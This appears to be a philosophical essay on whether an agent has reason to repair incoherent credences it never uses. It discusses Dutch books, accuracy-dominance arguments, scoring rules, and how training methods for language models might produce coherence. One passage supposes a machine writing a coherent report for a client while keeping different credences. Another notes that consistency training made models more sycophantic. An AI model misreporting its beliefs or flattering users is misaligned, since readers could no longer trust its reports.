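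It can be hard to tell whether a belief informs an agent's choices. Levinstein observes that someone who takes an umbrella in either rain or snow is really betting on "rain or snow". This person may never make a decision about snow alone, but their credence in snow still affects whether they take the umbrella.

Incoherent beliefs do no damage of this kind if the agent never uses them together. Easwaran and Stern adapt an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a man believes that the main street of his town runs roughly east to west, that the railway runs roughly north to south, and that the two are roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. But he uses his beliefs about streets to get around town and his beliefs about trains to reach other cities, so the inconsistency never spoils his plans. It would spoil them if he tried to find his way along the main street by watching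 the trains.

In the coin example, the sand credence changes whether the agent buys a ticket, so by definition it isn't idle. Inference therefore gives no reason to repair idle credences. The example does show that a credence can look idle, because nobody will ever bet on its subject, and still affect a choice.

### Leaving the repair until it is needed

The sand agent can easily answer this by storing 0.6 and 0.6 and normalizing them when it needs them, which means dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1. In the coin example, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, the credence in heads becomes 0.5, and the agent declines the ticket.

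The same reply works against the one-in-a-million choice. If the repair would take as much effort later as it does now, an agent that waits until the choice arises will almost certainly never have to make the repair, and will still get the whole benefit if the choice does arise. So the slight chance of a choice gives the agent a reason to be able to repair its credences about the sand, but hardly any reason to repair them today.

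Waiting to correct an error stops working when the agent can no longer detect it. Suppose the machine calculated its credence of 0.6 in heads last week, saved it, and set its credence in tails to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The saved credences sum to 1, so when somebody offers the 55-cent ticket, the machine has nothing to normalize and buys it. To avoid this, it would have had to correct the weights when it did the averaging, before it faced any choice.

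The machine may also check the wrong sum. Dividing the number of grains by three leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.4 in each remainder and 0.6 in the denial of each. The two credences in each pair sum to 1, so a machine that checks only such pairs finds no fault. But exactly one of the three remainders is correct, so the credences in them should sum to 1, and they sum to 1.2. If the machine buys a ticket on each remainder for 40 cents, it pays $1.20 and gets $1.00 back.

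Checking a simple sum does not reveal every incoherence. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a trader values a ticket on one event at 60 cents, a ticket on a second event given the first at 70 cents, and a ticket on both events at 20 cents. The first two prices imply that the third should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. If the trader buys ten tickets of each of the first two kinds and sells ten of the third, they lose at least a dollar whatever happens.

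A different difficulty arises when the two credences in an incoherent pair guide different people's actions. Easwaran and Stern describe two congressmen from the same party who sit in different chambers. Paul has credence 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and Mitch has credence 1/3. Paul takes an action that gains the party one point in the polls if the market rises and loses it two if the market falls. Mitch takes one that gains the party a point if the market falls and loses it two if the market rises. Each man's gamble is fair by his own credence, but the party loses a point either way. Neither can prevent the loss by normalizing when he acts, because each knows only his own credence.

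Easwaran and Stern argue that Paul and Mitch need to agree on their credences about the market, not only on a joint plan, because they don't yet know which options each will face. To be ready for those options, they have to agree in advance on how much potential loss is worth risking for a given gain, and a credence supplies that ratio. If many copies of a program act at once without time to communicate, they would also have to settle their credences beforehand.

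This is a good reason to repair credences early, but only those with a fair chance of guiding one of the copies. The reason also depends on the actors being able to coordinate at some point. Easwaran and Stern think that parties are under pressure to be coherent only if they share a goal and can coordinate to pursue it. If the law bars a party donor from discussing strategy with Paul, the donor might undo Paul's work by accident, and Easwaran and Stern don't consider the pair irrational for it.

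### Beliefs that others can read

All of this assumes that a belief affects the world only through the choices of the agent that holds it. A belief that others can read is an exception, because it can also affect their choices. For example, the machine's trading partner refuses to deal with it after finding that its credences are 0.6 and 0.6.

Suppose the partner is a client whose contract is worth $50 to the machine, and the machine thinks there is one chance in a thousand of losing it in this way. The repair is then worth 5 cents, which is 5,000 times what it was worth against the one-in-a-million choice. This figure doesn't depend on the decision weight, so it would be the same even if the machine's planning routines couldn't reach the credences.

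But the gain comes from pleasing the client, and some clients may want something other than coherence. Bostrom notes that an agent can have reason to change its goals to suit the preferences of others, or to frustrate them. The same is true of its beliefs. A client from a sect that holds the number of grains to be odd would prefer credences of 0.9 in odd and 0.1 in even to 0.5 in each, and might be happier still with 0.9 and 0.6, which are incoherent. If the client can read only a report that the machine writes, the machine can make the report coherent without changing its credences.

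An inspector may also want to exploit the machine. A trader who has read its two credences of 0.6 knows which two tickets to sell it, so the chance that it will face a choice about the sand is no longer one in a million.

The machine has another kind of reason to be coherent if a second machine with the same goals looks up its credences and acts on them. The credences guide none of the first machine's own choices, but they can still affect whether its goals are met. This is Paul and Mitch's situation, except that one machine has all the beliefs and the other takes all the actions.

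Strictly speaking, the fact that a client can read the machine's belief isn't an outcome-based reason, because the client's refusal doesn't result from any action that the belief guides. It is still a practical reason, and a machine that cared only about results would respond to it.

### Agents built for many tasks

An agent with only one job can be ignorant of most things, but the more varied the tasks it has to be ready for, the less freedom it has in what it believes. When Levinstein's Alice decides whether to take her umbrella, she needs to know only whether her credence in rain should be above or below 2/5. If she also faces choices with cutoffs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, she can get all of them right only if her credence is correct to within about a tenth.

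Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem along these lines in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem concerns an agent that fully observes the state of its environment and pursues goals made up of many steps. If the agent's chance of success is close enough to the best possible across a wide enough range of such goals, its choices alone reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

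Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. An experimenter lets the agent choose one of two goals for a hundred presses, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent should choose the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, it is acting as though the door opens on about 30% of presses. This estimate becomes more accurate with goals that cover more presses and with a more capable agent.

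An agent with this sort of accuracy can be only slightly incoherent. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't, the errors in the two credences add up to at least 0.2, whatever the event's true probability. So an agent whose errors are all below 0.1 can't have both credences.

The theorem covers the effects of the agent's own actions, though, and whether the Sahara now has an even number of grains of sand isn't one of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that only ever pursues its next step. And the experimenter recovers a pattern in the agent's choices, so a machine could store a contradictory credence about the door elsewhere, as long as it never acted on it.

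The researcher John Wentworth's "Gooder Regulator" theorem describes what an agent has to remember. A regulator, meaning a device that controls some system, receives data about the system and must summarize it. It then learns which of many games it has to play, and chooses its move using the summary. Suppose the games are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states would change the best move in at least one of them. Wentworth proves that an optimal regulator's summary must then preserve the full set of probabilities that the data support. If the summary is also as small as possible, it contains nothing else.

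This argument can't explain why an agent would become coherent, because it assumes an optimal regulator, which already chooses by expected value with coherent probabilities. It also counts against storing beliefs that never inform a choice. If the best choice in every possible game is the same whether the number of grains of sand is odd or even, the smallest adequate summary leaves that fact out.

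Both theorems support the idea that an agent prepared for almost anything will have few idle credences, and that the credences it uses will be close to coherent. Neither theorem gives the agent a reason to repair its remaining idle credences.

### Which credences are still idle

The unlikely choice, the chain of inference and the demands of varied tasks all matter because they bring a credence into use, or at least make the agent think it might be used. They reduce the number of idle credences, perhaps drastically. A general-purpose machine would often be wrong if it treated a belief as useless merely because nobody would bet on its subject. But if the agent is certain, and right, that no choice or inference will ever use its credences about the sand, these considerations give it no reason to change them.

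Only the inspecting client gives the agent a practical reason to repair a credence that really is idle. Even then, deleting both credences would satisfy a client who dislikes contradictions just as well as repairing one, unless the client also wants to know the machine's credences about the sand.

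## The view that beliefs answer to truth whether or not they are used

People often criticize a belief without asking what anyone will do with it. Someone who thinks Napoleon died in 1850 is wrong by 29 years, even if the date never comes up again. Under an alethic norm, a belief is good or bad according to its truth or accuracy, regardless of its use.

A norm of truth can apply to credences that never inform a choice. But a credence of 0.6 that the number of grains of sand is odd can't simply be false, because it isn't a statement. To fault incoherent credences about the sand under this norm, one has to explain how credences can be closer to the truth or further from it, and why incoherent ones do worse.

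### A Dutch book as a symptom

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, imagines agents who, like the Zen monk, have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thinks rain more likely than "rain or snow", something is surely wrong with its beliefs. He thinks it would be far-fetched to say that the real trouble is the inconsistent preferences the agent would have if it developed any.

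He therefore looks for a fault in the credences themselves, using the Dutch book. A credence of 0.6 in "odd" sanctions 60 cents as a fair price for the one-dollar ticket, other things being equal. If someone could work out from a set of prices alone how to inflict a sure loss on anyone who trades at them, something is wrong with the prices. If one set of beliefs sanctions all of those prices, something is wrong with the beliefs. The sand credences sanction paying $1.20 for a certain dollar. This is a fault even if nobody offers the tickets and the agent has no inclination to buy them, because a belief can justify a price without causing anyone to pay it.

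Ramsey and de Finetti defined credences in terms of betting preferences. Christensen replies that anyone who proposes the probability laws as a norm must admit that an agent can strongly believe P without believing "P or Q" strongly enough, since otherwise the norm would have nothing to forbid. But if a belief can occur without the other beliefs that ought to go with it, he sees no reason why it couldn't also occur without the preferences that ought to go with it.

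The weak point is the claim about what a credence sanctions. On Hedden's rule, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 make 50 cents the fair price for each ticket, so there is no sure loss. Christensen anticipates a related worry, that the link between credences and prices comes from expected utility theory, which already assumes the probability laws. He answers that a person who knew nothing of those laws could still find the link natural. That seems right for a single credence, but it is less clear that such a person would have any firm intuition about two credences that conflict. Christensen doesn't claim to have a conclusive proof, and a footnote in his paper mentions another approach, then in manuscript, that doesn't use bets.

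### Measuring closeness to the truth

The philosopher James Joyce published an argument for this view in 1998 and revised it in 2009. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, he treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. He distinguishes an estimate from a guess, which gets no credit for being close. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual value, so 1/4 is a fine estimate of the truth value of "the top card is a spade", although the only sensible guesses are 0 and 1.

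His basic requirement on any measure of accuracy is truth-directedness. If one set of credences is at least as close to the truth as another on every proposition, and closer on some, the measure must rate it as more accurate. This counts against a credence of 0.9 in a tautology, because 0.95 is closer to the truth in every possible case. But it doesn't settle the sand example, where lowering the credence in "odd" from 0.6 to 0.5 brings it closer to the truth if the number is even and further away if it is odd. Lowering the credence in "not odd" has the opposite effects. Comparing the pairs therefore requires a rule for weighing one error against the other.

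The most popular rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors. If the number of grains is odd, the credence in "odd" is off by 0.4 and the credence in "not odd" by 0.6, so the total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the number is even, the errors swap and the total is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are each off by 0.5, for a total of 0.50 in either case. The original credences are therefore accuracy-dominated, meaning that some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible case.

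The reason is visible on a graph with the credence in "odd" on one axis and the credence in "not odd" on the other. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving to (0.5, 0.5) brings the credences closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to each corner falls by the squared distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

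The reduction in error can also be explained without a diagram. The agent has credence 0.6 in each of two propositions, exactly one of which is true. The statistician Allan Murphy showed that average squared error is the sum of two parts. The first measures how far credences stray from the proportion of truths among the propositions that receive them, and the second measures how badly they separate truths from falsehoods. For the sand pair, the parts are 0.01 and 0.25. For credences of 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25. Neither pair separates truths from falsehoods at all, so their errors differ only because 0.6 is higher than the proportion of truths.

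The arithmetic is the same as in the practical calculation with c set to 2. In that calculation, c depended on the choices the agent expected to face, whereas here the theorist stipulates it by using the Brier score, so it stays at 2 however useless the belief is.

A coherent pair of credences dominates 0.6 and 0.6 only if its credence in "odd" is between about 0.49 and 0.51. The obvious repair is to keep 0.6 for "odd" and lower "not odd" to 0.4. This gives a total squared error of 0.32 if the number is odd and 0.72 if it is even, so it is more accurate than the original pair only if the number is odd.

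### From the theorem to a verdict

The sand example uses one measure and one pair of credences. Joyce wanted a result for every incoherent set of credences and every reasonable measure, so in 1998 he listed conditions that a reasonable measure must meet. One condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* discusses at length, is that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be less inaccurate than either. Joyce's reason was that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue".

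This condition is almost enough to settle the sand example. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are as inaccurate as credences of 0.4 and 0.4 on any measure that depends only on the size of the errors and treats the two propositions alike. The midpoint, 0.5 and 0.5, must therefore be more accurate than either. The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's motive supports only a weaker condition, on which the midpoint must be no less accurate. He also showed that some measures meet this weaker condition and all of Joyce's other conditions but don't give the result Joyce needed.

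In 2009, Joyce conceded that his original conditions were too strong and not all well justified. His new theorem concerns propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "odd" and "not odd". It requires a measure of inaccuracy that is truth-directed, gives finite penalties that vary continuously with the credences, and never makes a coherent set of credences unreasonable in advance. On any such measure, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has any such rival.

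As first printed, the requirement about coherent sets ruled out a measure only if some rival did at least as well as a coherent set in every case and strictly better in at least one. Joyce has since added a note to the paper deleting the "strictly better" condition, so a rival that ties in every case now rules the measure out too. This change matters for absolute error, which adds up the errors without squaring them. In the sand example, any pair's total if the number is odd and its total if the number is even sum to 2, so no pair can beat another in one case without losing to it in the other. Absolute error therefore passes the printed test. But the corrected test excludes it, because the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6 has a total of 1 in both cases, the same as the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5.

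Most recent versions of the argument start from strictly proper scoring rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the strongest theorem now available covers every continuous strictly proper measure. For the sand pair, the proof is short. By the definition of strict propriety, an agent with a coherent credence of 0.5 expects a lower penalty from 0.5 than from 0.6. Each expected penalty is half the penalty for that credence in a truth plus half the penalty for it in a falsehood. Doubling it gives the total penalty for holding that credence in one truth and one falsehood. So credences of 0.5 and 0.5 dominate 0.6 and 0.6 on every strictly proper measure that adds the penalties and scores both propositions the same way.

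Judging the agent's rationality from this requires a rule from the theory of choice, that rationality forbids an option if another is better in every possible case. The encyclopedia's version also requires that no other option be at least as good as the better one in every case and better in some. The rule is plausible only when the option taken doesn't influence the facts. Suppose a mind-reader will make a proposition true if you hold certain incoherent credences about it, and will otherwise arrange for your credences to be inaccurate. You will then be more accurate with the incoherent ones. The sand case meets the condition, because the sand's parity doesn't depend on what a machine believes about it.

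Aaron Bronfman found a different gap, which is that different measures may favour different replacements, and a replacement that is safe on one measure may be risky on another. The sand credences illustrate this if errors about "odd" count three times as much as errors about "not odd". The pairs that dominate 0.6 and 0.6 then have a credence in "odd" between about 0.54 and 0.56, and none of them dominates it when errors count equally. Joyce compares an agent in this position to a Bostonian who learns that one theory of well-being favours moving to Sydney and another favours the remote mining town of Coober Pedy. Each theory ranks the other's choice below Boston, so it doesn't follow that the Bostonian would be better off in Australia. But the problem disappears if one measure is correct in a given context, even if we don't know which. Equal weights seem hard to dispute for a proposition and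 its denial.

Evidence can also conflict with dominance. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates this one changes the credence in heads, which is the only one that matches the evidence. Changing only the credence in tails would improve accuracy on one outcome and reduce it on the other. The agent would do better to keep 0.7 and lower its credence in tails to 0.3, although this would make it less accurate if the coin landed tails. So dominance can show that something is wrong with a set of credences without showing how to fix it. In the sand example, the agent has no evidence for 0.6, and the dominating pair of 0.5 and 0.5 is also a sensible repair.

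### Gibbard's objection

Absolute error is truth-directed, meaning that moving a credence towards the truth always lowers the penalty. Anyone who uses it therefore rewards closeness to the truth and nothing else. Maher defended it as the natural measure because teachers in effect use it when they average a student's marks. Joyce answered that archers don't measure accuracy this way. If they added the horizontal and vertical errors, an arrow 8 inches straight above the bull's-eye would count as more accurate than one 6 inches away on the diagonal. Both ways of measuring are natural in some settings, so naturalness won't settle which one suits credences.

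Absolute error neither penalises nor rewards incoherence in the sand example, but it rewards incoherence when there are three possibilities. Suppose a coherent agent has credence 1/3 in each possible remainder when the number of grains is divided by three. Its absolute errors add up to 4/3 whichever remainder is correct. An agent with credence 0 in each remainder has an error of 1 for the correct remainder and 0 for the others, so its total is 1. The incoherent agent therefore does better in every case, even though it is certain that none of the three remainders is correct and one of them must be.

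Some other measures of error have the same problem. If one raises each error to a power before adding them, the lowest penalty goes to the equal credences in the three remainders that the table lists for that power.

| Power of the error | Best credence in each remainder | Sum of the three credences | Penalty at that credence | Penalty at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
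| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

All four measures reward closeness to the truth, but only squaring favours a coherent answer. Joyce notes that two is the only power that yields a strictly proper rule.

In 2008 the philosopher Allan Gibbard concluded from such cases that a concern for truth does not by itself select the measures that favour coherent credences. By Schervish's theorem, each of those measures could have arisen from averaging the practical losses of an agent that uses its credences to choose. Gibbard uses the term "guidance value" for the worth of credences as guides to action in pursuit of other goals. The measures Joyce needs score credences as if an agent were going to act on them.

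This is not a serious problem for credences that an agent uses, since the agent has to consider their guidance value anyway. It is awkward for idle credences, because it isn't obvious why anyone should judge a credence that will never guide anything by a measure suited to guides. Someone who values truth for its own sake could apparently use absolute error for idle credences and squared error for the rest, and would then find no fault with idle credences of 0.6 and 0.6.

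### Replies on behalf of strictly proper rules

Joyce replies indirectly, by applying part of Gibbard's own argument to a purpose other than action. A credence is modest if an agent who holds it expects some other credence to be more accurate. For example, if inaccuracy is measured by absolute error, an agent with credence 0.6 in "odd" expects a penalty of 0.48 from keeping that credence and only 0.40 from moving to certainty. Gibbard had argued that an agent can't sensibly rely on modest credences to estimate the value of its actions, and Joyce argues that the same holds for estimating anything. He compares such an agent to a person who thinks "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

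He then observes that any coherent set of credences could be the right one to hold, given suitable evidence. If an agent knows only that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, its credence in heads should be 0.6. A good measure shouldn't make that credence modest. Since the same is true of every other coherent set of credences, the measure must be strictly proper.

The philosopher Alan Hájek objected that not every set of credences could match known chances. For example, the proposition that a remote digit of pi is 7 has no objective chance, or at least none between 0 and 1. Joyce suggests in a footnote that if the same measure of accuracy applies to all propositions, it is enough for some proposition to have a chance equal to the credence. A measure that is fair to a credence of 0.1 about a ten-sided die is then fair to a credence of 0.1 about pi.

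A second objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, is that the same reasoning could protect incoherent credences. Suppose a mischievous god convinces an agent that credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are the only rational response to its evidence. If the agent should then adopt those credences, a good measure shouldn't count against them either. The natural reply, that no testimony could make incoherent credences rational, assumes the conclusion of the argument for coherence.

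Joyce's reply to Gibbard replaces reliance in action with reliance in estimation, but an agent may have no occasion to estimate anything from its credences about the sand. To cover such idle credences, Joyce has to hold that a self-undermining credence is defective even if nobody ever consults it. Many people would agree, just as they would find something wrong if a person who never goes outdoors thought "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is." But this is an additional claim about what makes a state of mind good, and it doesn't follow from the idea that being closer to the truth is better.

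Later defenders try to do without it. Robbie Williams and Richard Pettigrew start from Ramsey's remark that if a person is going to have the same degree of belief that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, it would be best for that degree to equal the proportion that are. A measure of accuracy passes their test if, among sets that give every proposition the same credence, it ranks as most accurate the one whose credence equals the proportion of truths. One in three remainders is correct, so the best equal credence has to be 1/3, and only squaring passes among the four powers in the table. Among measures that are continuous and add up the penalties for individual credences, exactly the strictly proper ones pass.

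The test does not refer to action, but for the sand it comes close to assuming what it is meant to show. One of the two propositions is true, so the test directly requires 0.5 and 0.5 to beat 0.6 and 0.6, and no theorem is needed. Joyce had rejected a similar principle as a starting point in 2009, because a doubter would want to know what stops a rational person from believing both Y and its denial to degree 0.45 while admitting that exactly half of the two are true. The theorem adds more for a pair such as 0.7 and 0.6, which the test does not cover.

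Gabrielle Kerbel, building on a suggestion by Sophie Horowitz, scores credences by the guesses they license. The agent must guess either that the number of grains is odd or that a coin with a known chance of heads will land heads. An agent whose credence in "odd" is 0.6 should guess "odd" if the chance of heads is below 0.6 and heads if it is above. A correct guess scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. Credences of 0.6 in both "odd" and "even" give a total of 1.24 correct guesses from the two propositions, averaged over coins of every bias, while credences of 0.5 in both give 1.25. The difference of 0.01 equals the expected saving in dollars from randomly priced tickets.

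The guesses have no practical payoff, so the only value at stake is being right. Gibbard could still reply that a guess is a small decision aimed at truth, and that an agent that will never guess about the sand has no more use for good guesses than for good bets.

Conor Mayo-Wilson and Greg Wheeler question whether accuracy can be measured with numbers like 0.52 and 0.50. In the practical calculation, the numbers are based on an agent's preferences between gambles. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage showed how to construct a scale from such preferences, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that their methods are not available for a purely epistemic value. This is a particular problem for idle credences, because they inform no choices from which a scale could be constructed.

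Absolute error is still a poor measure of how well an agent represents the world, because it rewards an agent for being certain that each of three remainders is wrong when one of them must be correct. That seems to be a bad state whether or not the agent has any plans. This judgment doesn't depend on action, but it does assume that beliefs should fit together, so it will only reassure people who already find idle incoherence objectionable and won't persuade others.

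### Truths that are not worth having

Even with a strictly proper measure, accuracy about one subject may matter less than accuracy about another. In *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, Levinstein (2018) imagines a man who writes a Wikipedia article about the history of his front lawn. The editors reject it because the information isn't important, but they publish articles on quasars and medieval heresies, which are no more useful to the average reader. So some propositions have an epistemic importance separate from their usefulness.

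The simplest way to allow for this is to multiply each squared error by a weight. If both sand propositions have a weight of one in a million, the totals become 0.00000052 and 0.00000050. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 still have the lower total in both cases, and the rule requires only that one option be better in every case, so the verdict is unchanged.

Levinstein raises the harder problem that a fact's importance can depend on how things turn out. Facts about Lyndon Johnson's boyhood are worth knowing because he became president, and he almost lost a Senate race when losing would have ended his career. Suppose someone who knows little American history has credence 0.4 that Johnson was close to his father and became president, 0.1 that he was close but did not become president, 0.1 that he became president but was not close, and 0.4 that neither is true. This person's credence that Johnson was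 close to his father is 0.5. But if accuracy on this point matters three times as much when he became president, they should expect a lower weighted penalty from a credence of 0.65, because he was probably close to his father if he became president, so the weighted measure is no longer proper. Levinstein proves that when weights vary in this way, any smooth, truth-directed measure that adds up the penalties for individual credences becomes improper.

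Without propriety, the general theorem fails, but the verdict on the sand still holds if "odd" and "not odd" matter equally in each possible case. If the weight in some case is w, the totals there are 0.52w and 0.50w, so the coherent pair is better wherever w is above zero.

But w might be zero. Levinstein's weights are always positive, and examples about lawns tend to show only that a fact matters less than the laws of physics. If the parity of the sand has no epistemic importance in any possible case, every pair of credences about it has a total of zero, as in the practical argument when the agent was certain she would face no choice. The coherent pair is then no longer strictly better, so the incoherent pair violates no dominance rule.

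If the parity matters in some cases but not in others, the coherent pair is never worse and sometimes better. Joyce's rule for credences still excludes the incoherent pair, because a rival need only be at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The encyclopedia's rule does not exclude it, because the rival must be better in every case.

Joyce's requirement of truth-directedness says that moving closer to the truth on any proposition always improves the score. This excludes a weight of zero, so in effect he assumes that no proposition is completely unimportant. A critic can reject that assumption and still accept the measurements. On what Joyce calls the austere view, accuracy depends only on credences and truth values, not on the importance of the proposition. By the usual measures, credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation are further from the truth than 0.5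 in each, even if the subject isn't worth being right about, just as a clock can be ten minutes slow even if nobody looks at it. The subject's importance does affect whether the greater distance makes the agent's beliefs any worse overall.

### Correcting a belief or dropping it

The accuracy argument compares sets of credences about the same propositions, but an agent with an idle pair could also have no credences about the sand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the same numbers to show the problem with including this option in the comparison. Credences of 0.5 in "odd" and 0.5 in "not odd" have a total penalty of 0.50. Dropping the credence in "not odd" reduces the total to 0.25, and dropping both reduces it to zero.

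Using the average penalty per credence removes the reward for having fewer beliefs, but it favors an agent whose only credence is certainty in a single tautology. That agent has an average penalty of zero, which no set of uncertain beliefs can match. Jennifer Carr, who first examined the problem, compared it to the difficulty in ethics of ranking populations of different sizes, and Pettigrew has proved an impossibility result like those in that field. Until someone solves the problem, the argument supports preferring the pair of beliefs 0.5 and 0.5 to the pair 0.6 and 0.6, but it doesn't help decide whether a machine should keep beliefs about the sand.

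The better pair represents the world better, and the agent can know this without counting any grains. Joyce describes scoring rules as tools that third parties can use to assess the quality of opinions, and contrasts them with the penalties an employer might use to make a weather forecaster try harder. He says that believing is not an action, so a poor score is a criticism of the beliefs and doesn't imply that the believer should have done anything differently. He adds that an agent may have incentives to hold beliefs that are very far from the ideal.

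## The view that coherence is a byproduct of training and reasoning

A machine's credences about the sand in the Sahara might be coherent even if they never inform its choices. If the machine forms all its credences by one method, and that method yields coherent credences about the weather, it will probably yield coherent credences about the sand too. Similarly, a shop till adds telephone numbers as correctly as prices, although nobody needs the sum of two telephone numbers, because it adds all numbers the same way.

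On this view, a machine's credences about matters that never inform its choices are coherent because of how it reasons or how people trained it, so it needs no reason to repair them. This makes the view easier to test than the claim that truth is the standard for beliefs, and several recent experiments on language models bear on it.

### One model behind every answer

A machine that stores a separate number for every proposition can easily end up with two that conflict. It could instead keep a set of theories about the world and calculate each credence when it needs one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early account of the Scientist AI design from the research organization LawZero, describes such a calculation. The machine answers every question by averaging the theories' predictions, with each theory weighted by its probability given the data.

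Suppose the machine has two theories about deserts. The first implies nothing about whether the number of grains is odd, so it gives "odd" a probability of 0.5. On the second, which is far-fetched, grains nearly always form in pairs, and "odd" has a probability of 0.1. If the machine gives the theories weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its credence in "odd" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, and its credence in "not odd" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. These sum to 1 because each theory's probabilities do, and a weighted average of coherent predictions is coherent.

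The two credences sum to 1 only if the machine uses the same weights for both questions. If the wording of the second question led it to weight the theories equally, its credence in "not odd" would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the pair would sum to 1.16. But the calculation is the same whether or not anyone will use the answer. To have coherent credences about the weather and incoherent ones about sand, the machine would need a second method of reasoning, and it is hard to see why it would develop one.

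There are too many theories for any machine to carry out the full calculation, so the 2025 paper proposes training a neural network to approximate the average directly from the question. The average is coherent, but the network's approximations may not be, since its errors on two related questions can differ in size.

### How far accuracy limits incoherence

Developers can train a forecasting system by asking it questions whose answers they know and penalizing it by the Brier score. Suppose the system faces many statements for which it has equally good evidence, and 30% of them are true. It gets the lowest average penalty by answering 0.3 for each. Perfect training would therefore give the system the probabilities that its evidence supports. Those probabilities are coherent, so the system would be coherent too, even if nobody had checked its answers against each other.

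Even imperfect training limits incoherence, because the sum of an agent's credences in a statement and its denial can differ from 1 by at most the combined size of the errors in those two credences.

Before the system reaches this limit, a gain in accuracy can make it less coherent. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5 for "odd" and 0.5 for "not odd", and the system begins with credences of 0.8 and 0.2. These are coherent, but each is off by 0.3. Training then moves them to 0.6 and 0.6, each of which is off by only 0.1. The system is now more accurate, because its expected total Brier penalty has fallen from 0.68 to 0.52, but less coherent, because its credences sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Further training for accuracy would eventually remove the incoherence, but only by bringing both credences close to 0.5.

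Another difficulty is that nobody can score a credence about the sand without counting the grains, so accuracy training can improve that credence only indirectly, by changing a method the system also uses for other subjects.

It is uncertain how much coherence spreads in this way. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the standard ways of training language models score each answer separately. Supervised training rewards a model for reproducing a given answer to a given question, and reinforcement learning rewards each answer by itself. The paper allows that consistent answers may emerge from such training at a large enough scale, but only if the process that produced the data has regularities, the model is expressive enough, and the training data are broad enough. Pres and colleagues doubt that the data are broad enough, because developers have nearly exhausted the text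 that is easy to get and their models still give contradictory answers.

### Penalizing inconsistency directly

Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of related answers together. A consistency function gives a group 0 if its answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The developer adds the average of this function to the usual training objective, multiplied by a number that determines how much accuracy to give up for consistency.

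The accuracy part is necessary because consistency alone is too easy to achieve. A model that answered 0.5 to every yes-or-no question would pass every check that compares a statement with its denial. It would fail only a more demanding check, such as whether its credences in the three possible remainders after division by three sum to 1, since they would sum to 1.5. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

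A penalty that can only be 0 or −1 is the same for credences of 0.51 and 0.51 as for 0.9 and 0.9. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests a graded penalty based on de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books, equal to the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's own probabilities with stakes that add up to no more than one dollar. For events E₁ to Eₙ with stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the penalty is the maximum, over stakes b₁ to bₙ, of the bettor's lowest profit in any possible case. Each stake adds bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the profit if Eᵢ happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. A negative stake means that the bettor sells the ticket to the model.

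For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor does best by selling the model half a ticket on "odd" and half a ticket on "not odd". The model pays 30 cents for each half and gets 50 cents back in total, so the penalty is 0.10. The penalty is zero for 0.5 and 0.5, and for 0.9 and 0.1. Andrews stresses that coherence doesn't determine which probabilities a model should have, so this penalty can only supplement other kinds of training.

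A developer can apply such a penalty without knowing the answer to the question. Even a developer who can't score a model's accuracy about the Sahara can check whether its two credences sum to 1, so idle credences are as easy to penalize as any others. But if the developer includes questions about sand in the training, the model's coherence about sand is an intended result. It is a byproduct only if the developer penalizes inconsistency on other subjects and the model becomes coherent about sand as well.

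### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed proposal of this kind, the current version of LawZero's Scientist AI. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of causal theories and updating on a fixed body of data. The training penalty is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. The posterior is coherent, so incoherent answers always receive some penalty.

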